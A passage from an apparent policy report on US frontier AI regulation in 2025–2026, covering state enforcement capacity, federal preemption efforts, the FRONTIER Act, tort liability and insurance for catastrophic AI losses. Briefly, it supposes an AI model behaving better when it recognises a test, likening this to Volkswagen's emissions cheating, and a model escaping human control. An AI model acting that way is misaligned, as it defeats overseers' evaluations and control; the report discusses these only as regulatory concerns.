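The AI office belongs to the same department and can borrow its procedures, but the department has much more power over insurers than over AI developers. It licenses insurers, inspects them and can threaten to stop them from doing business. It could also hire from the many security specialists who already used common standards. Even so, more than three years passed between the regulation and the first charges. A similar delay under the RAISE Act would put New York's first AI case in 2030.

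California's air regulator, the Air Resources Board, has more technical capacity than either state's AI officials, with its own vehicle laboratory and well over 1,000 staff. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that some Volkswagen diesels polluted far more on the road than in official tests. The board's engineers tested the cars themselves and did not accept the company's explanations. The board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. In September 2015, the company admitted that its software detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them.

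An AI model might also behave better when it recognises a test. State officials could try out the public version of a model, much as the board's engineers could test an ordinary car, but they could not examine a model that a developer used only internally. The three frontier laws also do not let them withhold approval until the developer explains a suspicious result.

The board also has unusual authority under federal law. In 1967, when Congress barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars, it made an exception for California, which already had some. The EPA must waive the ban for California's rules unless it finds one of a few specific faults, and other states may copy those rules. Carmakers therefore have to account for California's rules even when the federal government disagrees with them.

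No federal law gives state AI regulators similar protection. Even the board's position has been less secure since June 2025, when Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of its waivers. California sued to restore them.

### How states could get more expertise

Sharing staff would be the cheapest improvement. The largest developers will file similar documents in three states, and hiring separate biologists and AI researchers in each state to read them would be wasteful. A joint team could write one technical assessment and leave each attorney general to decide whether to act on it. But under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, Cal OES may show summaries of internal risks only to staff with a specific need to know, so California might have to change its law before a joint team could read them.

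Groups of attorneys general already share lawyers and expert witnesses in large cases, as they did against the tobacco companies. These groups are good at investigating a known problem but less suited to reading routine filings, since they usually form after something has gone wrong.

Fees on developers could pay for permanent staff. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise $20 million a year from a company with $20 billion in revenue, about six times what California proposed to spend on SB 53 across all three agencies. An early version of SB 1047 would have let a new Frontier Model Division charge fees, but SB 53 relies on general taxes. New York divides its office's costs among large developers. Illinois will also charge a fee, although McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* noted before the bill became law that it did not specify the amount.

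A compulsory fee creates less of a conflict of interest than paying a private certifier, because the developer cannot take its money to a more lenient agency. But the fee revenue won't close the pay gap if civil service rules cap salaries. States could get around the caps by hiring contractors or borrowing university researchers for a year, provided they checked these people for ties to developers.

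Federal testing would help state agencies most with evaluations. Congress could pay CAISI to test models for states or require it to share its findings with them. But CAISI depends on developers' consent, and developers might share less if they expected the results to reach a state prosecutor. The Trump administration is also challenging state AI laws in court, so it seems unlikely to help enforce them.

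Illinois's emergency agency must list any federal requirements on incident reports, risk reduction and audits that are at least as strict as the state's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Complying with a listed requirement could then count as complying with the corresponding state rule, but no general federal requirement of this kind exists yet.

### What extra money cannot fix

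Hiring more people will not give a state access to all the information it needs. Federal intelligence agencies might know that a group was trying to make a pathogen and which step it could not complete. A developer's tests should then cover that step, but state reviewers would not know to look for it. Some state officials hold security clearances, but a state cannot demand classified information and would struggle to use it in open court.

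A state can generally set rules for a company that sells to its residents, even if the company trained its model in another state. Those rules are much harder to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights online and has no staff or assets in the United States. If the developer ignored fines from Illinois, people there could still download the model and run it on their own computers. Illinois could sue a local company that misused the model, but it could not make the developer repair copies already downloaded.

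## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While California and New York prepared to enforce their AI laws, President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress tried to override such laws. By December 2026 they had used three unrelated bills, an executive order, a proposal to Congress and a draft statement from the FTC. None had displaced a state law, although federal pressure may have helped persuade Colorado to weaken its AI law.

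### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But everything in such a bill must concern federal spending or revenue, so senators made the moratorium a condition of broadband grants. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the moratorium, and the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

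That November, Trump asked House Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation in the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Congress left it out. The following March, House leaders and the White House hoped to add such a ban to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Attaching the ban to popular or essential bills let its supporters avoid negotiating over federal AI rules, but it offered nothing to lawmakers who wanted those rules.

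On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cuts off states with "onerous" AI laws from any BEAD money left over after paying for their networks. BEAD is a federal broadband programme, and its leftover funds total roughly $20 billion across the country.

The order also called for a legislative proposal and a policy statement on when the FTC Act overrides state AI laws. The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reported that, under the proposed statement, a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

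### Why state laws stayed in force

Executive Order 14365 instructs federal officials and cannot itself displace state law. It can lead to a lawsuit, which a judge decides. The March framework was a request to Congress. The FTC's statement, even in final form, would only explain how the agency interprets a statute.

The Supreme Court considered a similar statement in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug had sued the manufacturer in Vermont for failing to warn of the danger. The Food and Drug Administration had written in the introduction to a 2006 rule that its approval of a drug's label preempted such suits. The court refused to defer to that view and upheld the verdict in her favour, partly because Congress had not authorised the agency to decide which state laws federal law displaced. The FTC's statement is open to the same objection.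 The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told the FTC in July that it had no authority to preempt state law.

Some people who favour lighter regulation also doubt that executive action will be enough. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

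### The administration's legal arguments

The task force could win a case by showing that a state law conflicts with an existing federal one. Executive Order 14365 suggested a conflict with the FTC Act's ban on deception. The argument is that a state forces a developer to deceive its users if it makes the developer change a model's accurate answers to avoid discriminatory results. States can answer that the developer could obey both laws by telling users about the change. The argument applies particularly poorly to California's SB 53, because publishing a safety framework does not change a model's answers.

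The administration also argues that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. Courts strike down state laws that favour local businesses, or that burden trade far more than they benefit the state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. Like California's ban, the three frontier laws apply the same rules to developers wherever they are based.

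This argument would be stronger if companies could not obey every state's laws at once. At the December 2026 panel that Keith reported on, Matt Schruers of CCIA gave an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect or keep. The frontier laws conflict less sharply, since a report sent within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

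The Supreme Court ruled in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that Congress could withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Trump's condition on broadband funding is harder to defend because Congress did not write it. The 2021 broadband statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over leftover money, which is the administration's best argument, but the statute doesn't mention AI. A state can also refuse the money and keep its AI law.

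Free speech challenges may threaten disclosure laws more than any of these theories. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech, because that part forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could make the same objection to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. California could reply that test results and incident reports are mostly factual.

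### The suits over Colorado's law

No court has yet ruled on the administration's legal arguments in the most prominent case, which concerns Colorado's 2024 AI act. Trump's order had criticised the act by name, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

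When a legislature replaces a law under challenge, courts usually have nothing left to decide unless the new law causes the same harm. So the administration was rid of a law it disliked, but it had no precedent to use against California or New York.

The suits probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but they do not fully explain its retreat. Polis expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature postponed it in August 2025, before Trump issued his order.

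On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, HB 286, and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so the administration did not need to sue. Republican voters did not seem to hold the White House's opposition against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

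### The June 2026 discussion draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, which the moratorium had not done. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would have let them regulate how people used the models.

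Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the state laws that Trahan's office expected the draft to override, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data. Her office described the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Under the draft, state attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal rules.

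Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that unions and consumer groups objected to the preemption clause, and that several leading House Democrats on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter on June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption made it do more harm than good.

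The state lawmakers had reason to worry, because it is hard to regulate what a model does without affecting how its developer builds it. If a state prohibited chatbots from encouraging suicide, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into several bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules in another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on July 23.

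The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones.

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, have an independent audit every year, and register with the government |
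| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test would cover a company that has raised billions but sells little. The state laws exempt such a company from their strictest duties because the threshold for those duties is based only on revenue, at $500 million a year.

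Like Illinois's audit, the annual audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. At least every six months, the licensed organisation would judge whether the framework itself is good enough. Its test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which nobody can currently measure with much precision. The organisation would be immune from almost all lawsuits if it missed a danger, so the threat of losing its licence would have to keep it careful.

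Developers would have to report a theft of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, which California and New York do not require. The maximum fine for most violations would be $1 million per day. After 200 days, a developer that left out a $200 million precaution promised in its framework could therefore owe as much in fines as it had saved.

The Commerce Department could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, though Commerce could renew a final order. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for that reason in any other way. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would be unenforceable if the government issued it mainly because of such a risk.

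### What states would lose and keep

In exchange, section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The June draft limited this ban to three years, but the bill sets no end date. Fiefia still criticised a three-year limit at the December panel.

States could continue to enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. For instance, the woman poisoned by her household assistant's cleaning advice could still sue for negligence, because negligence law does not single out AI developers. Utah could have kept HB 286's requirement for a child protection plan but not its rules on safety plans and incident reports.

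The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bar as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a court might read the word "new" as limiting the bar to duties that states create later.

The part on incident reporting is also broader than the bill's stated purpose. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", even if the model is not a frontier model and the danger is not catastrophic. A developer of medical software might use it to challenge a state rule on reporting dangerous errors. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that drafting problems could affect laws protecting patients and consumers.

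The group also objected to the bill's timing. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, states would lose their frontier rules that day, but Commerce would have until June 30 to set up incident reporting, and existing large developers would have until January 1, 2028 to publish their frameworks. The largest developers would not have to hire a licensed organisation until a year after Commerce had licensed one with the capacity to take them on.

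Once operating, these rules would be stronger than any state's, because none of the three state laws requires an outsider to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate or lets officials suspend a model. This helps explain why Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, supported the narrower July bill. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that support in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. If the bar on state rules began only after the federal rules were working, the bill would probably reduce catastrophic risk. A permanent bar is harder to defend, because Congress might not update the federal rules as the technology changes.

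### Floor preemption and a sample rule

On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would replace the bar with floor preemption, leaving stricter state rules in force. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

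The table shows how each proposal would affect a hypothetical state law requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency within 48 hours.

| Proposal | Effect on the 48-hour rule |
|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years |
| Executive Order 14365 and the FTC statement | Stays in force unless a court strikes it down, though the state might lose broadband money |
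| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Probably unenforceable for three years, at least for models not yet released |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably unenforceable, with no end date |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Probably survives, because 48 hours is stricter than 72 |

Under Trahan's outline, the federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day one, but other comparisons would be harder. If the state with the 48-hour rule did not count stolen weights as an incident until someone was hurt, its law would be stricter than the federal one on timing but weaker on theft. A judge could compare the two laws provision by provision, keeping the 48-hour deadline and applying the federal definition of an incident. A judge who compared them as a whole might instead keep or discard the entire state law. Trahan's final text will need to specify which comparison applies and who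 makes it.

A federal minimum would protect people in states with no frontier AI law, but it would not give companies a single set of rules. Schruers said in December that preemption was not a goal in itself and that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". Trahan's outline would not provide one if many states went beyond the minimum. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. If Congress did so, states would have less reason to add their own rules, and companies might get much of the consistency they want.

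### What the 2026 election changed

From January 2027, Democrats will control which bills reach the floor in both chambers. This makes another moratorium without federal safety rules unlikely and lets Trahan advance her version without Obernolte. The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress, so she or someone else will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

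Democrats will still need help to pass a law. Their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. Trump can also veto legislation until January 2029, and Democrats are 11 votes short of overriding him in the Senate and about 30 short in the House. He could reject a federal minimum standard that left strict state laws in place, because he has tried hard to remove them.

The election did not affect the legal status of Executive Order 14365 or its task force, and existing state laws remain in force. But more states may now pass their own AI laws. Democrats gained six governorships, giving them 30, and won full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect one.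 Schruers expected Congress to do something but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

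## Liability and insurance for catastrophic AI losses

The FRONTIER Act would leave ordinary negligence law in place, so people hurt in an AI-assisted disaster could still sue the developer. They might have a good case, but collecting damages would be much harder.

### Suing a developer after an attack

Suppose a man with no scientific training uses a frontier model to make a pathogen that kills 100,000 people, and the victims' families sue the developer for negligence.

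The families could probably establish that the developer owed them a duty of care. A 2024 essay on Lawfare explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never used its product. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024) also treats the duty as applying to AI developers by default. But judges sometimes limit the duty when a customer's misconduct causes the harm. Car dealers, for instance, generally do not have to check that buyers have a driving licence.

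To prove a breach, the families would have to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as testing the model's knowledge of pathogens or protecting its weights from theft. They would also have to show that this precaution would have prevented the attack. If the man could have got the same help from a rival's freely available model, the precaution might have made no difference.

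The developer would then argue that it should not have to pay for someone else's crime. That defence worked in 1998, when a federal appeals court ruled that a fertiliser maker was not responsible for the bombers' use of its product in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. But in 2003 a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks sue the airlines and Boeing, because hijacking was one of the dangers that airport screening and cockpit doors were meant to prevent. In general, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it made that crime more likely.

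A frontier developer's position seems closer to that of the airlines than to that of the fertiliser maker. Its own safety framework probably names biological weapons as a danger, so it would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. State courts may still disagree about how far developers are responsible for misuse.

If a model escaped human control, the developer would have no criminal to blame. It also could not use the model's autonomy as a defence in California, where a 2025 law, AB 316, bars defendants from doing so.

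Negligence law has a larger gap for financial losses. It usually covers injuries and property damage, but purely financial harm only in narrow circumstances. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, shops that lost only sales might recover nothing, even if the developer had been careless. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

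Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the RAND report, would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer that its developer was negligent, even without expert testimony. Independent experts may be hard to find, since many experts outside the companies used to work for them or depend on them for access to models.

### Should a careful developer have to pay?

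Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers strictly liable for some of the harm their models cause. He argues that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent certain dangerous behaviours, so a court may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find it negligent to release the model at all. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was unpredictable. Developers have instead argued they took reasonable care.

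He objects to strict liability mainly because it would discourage useful models. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and robs someone. A developer that had to pay for every such crime might make the model refuse ordinary programming questions, even though most people who ask them are harmless. Weil would use subsidies to reward developers for the benefits they create. But a general subsidy would not change a developer's reasons for refusing a particular question, and the government would struggle to design a separate subsidy for every useful answer.

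Ramakrishnan's objection is persuasive for programming lessons but weaker for a model that can design new pathogens, because few people have a legitimate use for that ability and a developer could give those people separate access. A legislature could limit strict liability to such abilities, though hacking would be a difficult case because defenders need models that find software flaws as much as attackers do.

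### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem, since a developer still cannot pay more than it has. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes collecting some of the damages before a catastrophe happens. When a model causes an accident small enough for its developer to pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

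Suppose releasing a model creates a 10% chance of an accident costing $100 million, so the expected compensable harm is $10 million. The release also creates a 49 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe for which victims would collect nothing, so the expected uninsurable harm is $490 million. Dividing $490 million by $10 million gives $49 in punitive damages for every dollar of compensation.

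If the smaller accident happened, the developer would pay $100 million in compensation and $4.9 billion in punitive damages. Before release, the developer had a 10% chance of paying this $5 billion, so its expected cost was $500 million, equal to the total expected harm. A developer with $100 billion could afford the payment.

The single-digit guidance in *State Farm v. Campbell* would normally rule out such an award. The table compares a nine-to-one limit with Weil's formula.

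| Rule | Payment after the accident | Expected payment before release | Share of total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $100 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Nine-to-one limit | $1 billion | $100 million | 20% |
| Weil's formula | $5 billion | $500 million | 100% |

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages, and he wants to change it. Such damages usually require malice or recklessness, but his formula would require neither.

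A legislature could remove that requirement, but it could not overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution. The best precedent for an exception is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. By that reasoning, $4.9 billion is less than 1% of the harm the developer risked. But the court ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Most victims of the possible catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit, so the formula would probably face a serious challenge.

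Proof is another difficulty. Weil proposes strict liability, so that plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness, but the jury would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened. If it thought the chance was a tenth as high, the punitive damages in the example would fall from $4.9 billion to $490 million. Regulators face similar uncertainty, but they can revise a rule as they learn more.

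The formula could also encourage developers to prevent the wrong accidents. Suppose a $50 million software fix would eliminate the $100 million accident without making the catastrophe any less likely. Under Weil's formula, the fix would save the developer $500 million in expected payments, but the $490 million risk to the public would remain. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might do this. He would therefore base punitive damages on how much the uninsurable risk falls when a developer makes the smaller accident less likely. In this example the fix doesn't reduce the uninsurable risk, so punitive damages should be close to zero.

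That correction removes the bad incentive but leaves nothing to discourage the catastrophe. The same is true of any danger that comes without a warning accident. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous abilities. Insurers would charge for the risk before any accident, but this part of his plan depends on their being willing to sell the coverage.

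### What lawsuits discourage developers from learning

Ramakrishnan points out that the threat of a lawsuit can make a developer less willing to look for danger. A test showing that a model can help make a pathogen might save lives, but plaintiffs could also use it in court to prove that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages.

A company facing ruin might even take more risks. Suppose a developer with $100 billion learns that it will probably lose a $150 billion lawsuit. Its owners have little left to lose, so they might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to save the company.

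Legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that failed to investigate or disclose a harm. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had never hired outside investigators. Ramakrishnan thinks these measures are worth considering but probably too weak. In 2024 he suggested that detailed safety regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous AI abilities were emerging, and he called for legal duties to investigate risks before harm occurs, with independent checks.

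### What insurers will and won't cover

The large insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's version would exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to *The coverage gap*.

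In January 2026, standard exclusions for generative AI became available to insurers across the industry. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* (2026) lists three forms:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so a policy would still cover physical harm.
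- CG 35 08 is for separate policies covering products and completed work.

By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026). Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but doesn't require it to, and few policies seem to contain one so far. If the exclusions spread, a business that used a faulty model might have no insurance to compensate the people it injured, and those people would have more reason to sue the developer.

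Insurers worry most about one fault causing many claims. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but could not handle 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

Some insurers now sell policies for AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Testudo, both linked to the Lloyd's of London market, are also trying to cover AI losses that other policies don't. Some AI policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which might rule out most frontier models.

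The largest insurance cover publicly reported for a frontier AI developer is OpenAI's, at up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Insurance Journal (2025) noted that another person familiar with the policy thought the figure was significantly lower. A $300 million payout would cover 0.03% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe. The biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but Testudo's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that that much cover doesn't exist.

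OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. This may make payments more reliable, but it does not add to the money available, because a court could already take those funds to pay claims. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* (2026).

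### How the nuclear industry pays for accidents

Nuclear companies faced the same shortage in the 1950s. Insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each plant, and manufacturers did not want to risk bankruptcy. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided up to $500 million more from the government and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. From 1975 Congress gradually replaced the government's share with money from the industry.

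The system for large commercial reactors now has three layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Private insurers, using premiums from the plant's operator | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Operators of about 95 reactors, after an accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total, with up to 5% more for claims and legal costs |
| Congress | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

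If a nuclear accident cost $2 billion, private insurers would pay the first $500 million. The operators of all the country's reactors would then share the other $1.5 billion, or about $16 million per reactor. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years.

After a serious accident, operators also give up many legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. In return, nobody has to pay damages beyond the first two layers, which total about $16 billion. The law commits Congress to considering how to compensate victims for anything more, but does not guarantee them a particular sum.

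The worst American nuclear power accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, so the industry pool has never had to pay. A larger accident could exhaust it. In 2016 Japan's government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at about 7.9 trillion yen (roughly $70 billion at the time), more than four times the American limit.

A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If six developers each promised $10 billion, they could cover 6% of a $1 trillion loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the more basic problem that insurers, developers and victims might disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

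### Trout's proposals

Cristian Trout adapts the nuclear system to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Under his proposal, a developer would be strictly liable, up to a fixed maximum, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done so. Only the developer would be liable, so victims could not sue a hospital or software company that had used the model. The developer would have to carry insurance for this liability.

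Making one company solely liable for a disaster would prevent each business in the supply chain from assuming that another would pay. It would also spare insurers from covering the same disaster several times. But a hospital using the company's model, for example, would have no legal reason to guard against such a disaster unless another law punished carelessness.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI can become dangerous during development, for example if someone steals a model. An insurance requirement would therefore need to apply before a developer starts using a powerful model internally, rather than only at release.

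An industry pool like the nuclear industry's would give AI developers a reason to watch each other. If one company's disaster could cost each of the other members $10 billion, they would want to know whether it had skipped its tests. Members would also have to share security information with competitors, and regulators would have to stop them from using the pool to keep new companies out.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) separately proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for losses beyond private insurance. Developers would have to buy this cover and pay a fee equal to the expected loss from their own risk, even if no accident ever happened. The developer in the earlier example would therefore find the $200 million precaution worth buying.

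The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers' own. To encourage honest answers, it would reward those that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. The fees would help fund safety research.

The survey might encourage experts to answer honestly, but it could not make their answers accurate. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100 and half at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average implies a fee of about $5 billion. The geometric average, which gives less weight to high estimates, implies about $316 million. The fee would therefore differ almost sixteenfold depending on which average officials chose, and developers would lobby for the geometric one.

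Political pressure led the national flood insurance programme to undercharge many owners of risky homes for decades, and the programme owes the Treasury more than $20 billion. Federal insurance for AI would subsidise dangerous models if it were underpriced in the same way. But even an imperfect fee has an advantage over waiting for a lawsuit, because it would make developers pay something for a risk that currently costs them very little.

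### Would insurers make developers safer?

An insurer can demand precautions before it sells a policy. Underwriters now ask AI companies for evaluation results and for model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). If a company answers falsely, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim. Some insurers also run simulations, a kind of audit, to see how often a model makes mistakes.

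These checks mostly concern ordinary errors because the policies cover those errors. Suppose an insurer has sold $50 million of cover for a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Its expected payout for that event is $50,000, so it would lose money if it paid biologists $1 million to study the danger, even though society's expected loss is $1 billion. Insurers would have more reason to investigate if they sold larger policies, but they are reluctant to do so until they understand the risk.

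Insurance can also discourage honesty. The investor David Sacks suggested that insurers could strengthen the White House Accord because they might, in some circumstances, deny executives coverage over a safety problem that the company had reported internally. That threat might make executives fix problems sooner, but it might also lead them to avoid having problems recorded.

Evidence from other industries on whether insurance improves safety is mixed. Nuclear operators founded an inspection body after Three Mile Island, and their shared insurer considers its ratings when it sets premiums. That helped create pressure for safety, but the pressure did not come from insurers alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also shut down an unsafe plant. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic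 conclusion from cybersecurity.

Insurers could probably improve everyday AI safety, where they can learn from frequent claims, but the case for relying on them for catastrophic risks is weak. Trout himself presents insurance as an aid to regulation and expects insurers to lobby for stricter rules.

### Federal liability bills

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to widen AI developers' liability, the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), in September 2025. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had introduced a bill to narrow it, the RISE Act (S. 2081), in June.

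| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Treats AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue | Protects developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI |
| Who it affects | Developers, and some businesses that modify or misuse a system | Developers whose systems doctors, lawyers and other professionals use |
| Main conditions | The person suing must show a defect, carelessness, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product | The developer must publish a model card and design specification, and keep them up to date |
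| State law | Leaves stronger protections in place | Overrides state claims covered by the protection |
| Status in December 2026 | Does not appear to have passed either chamber | Does not appear to have passed either chamber |

Both bills will expire in January 2027 with the current Congress.

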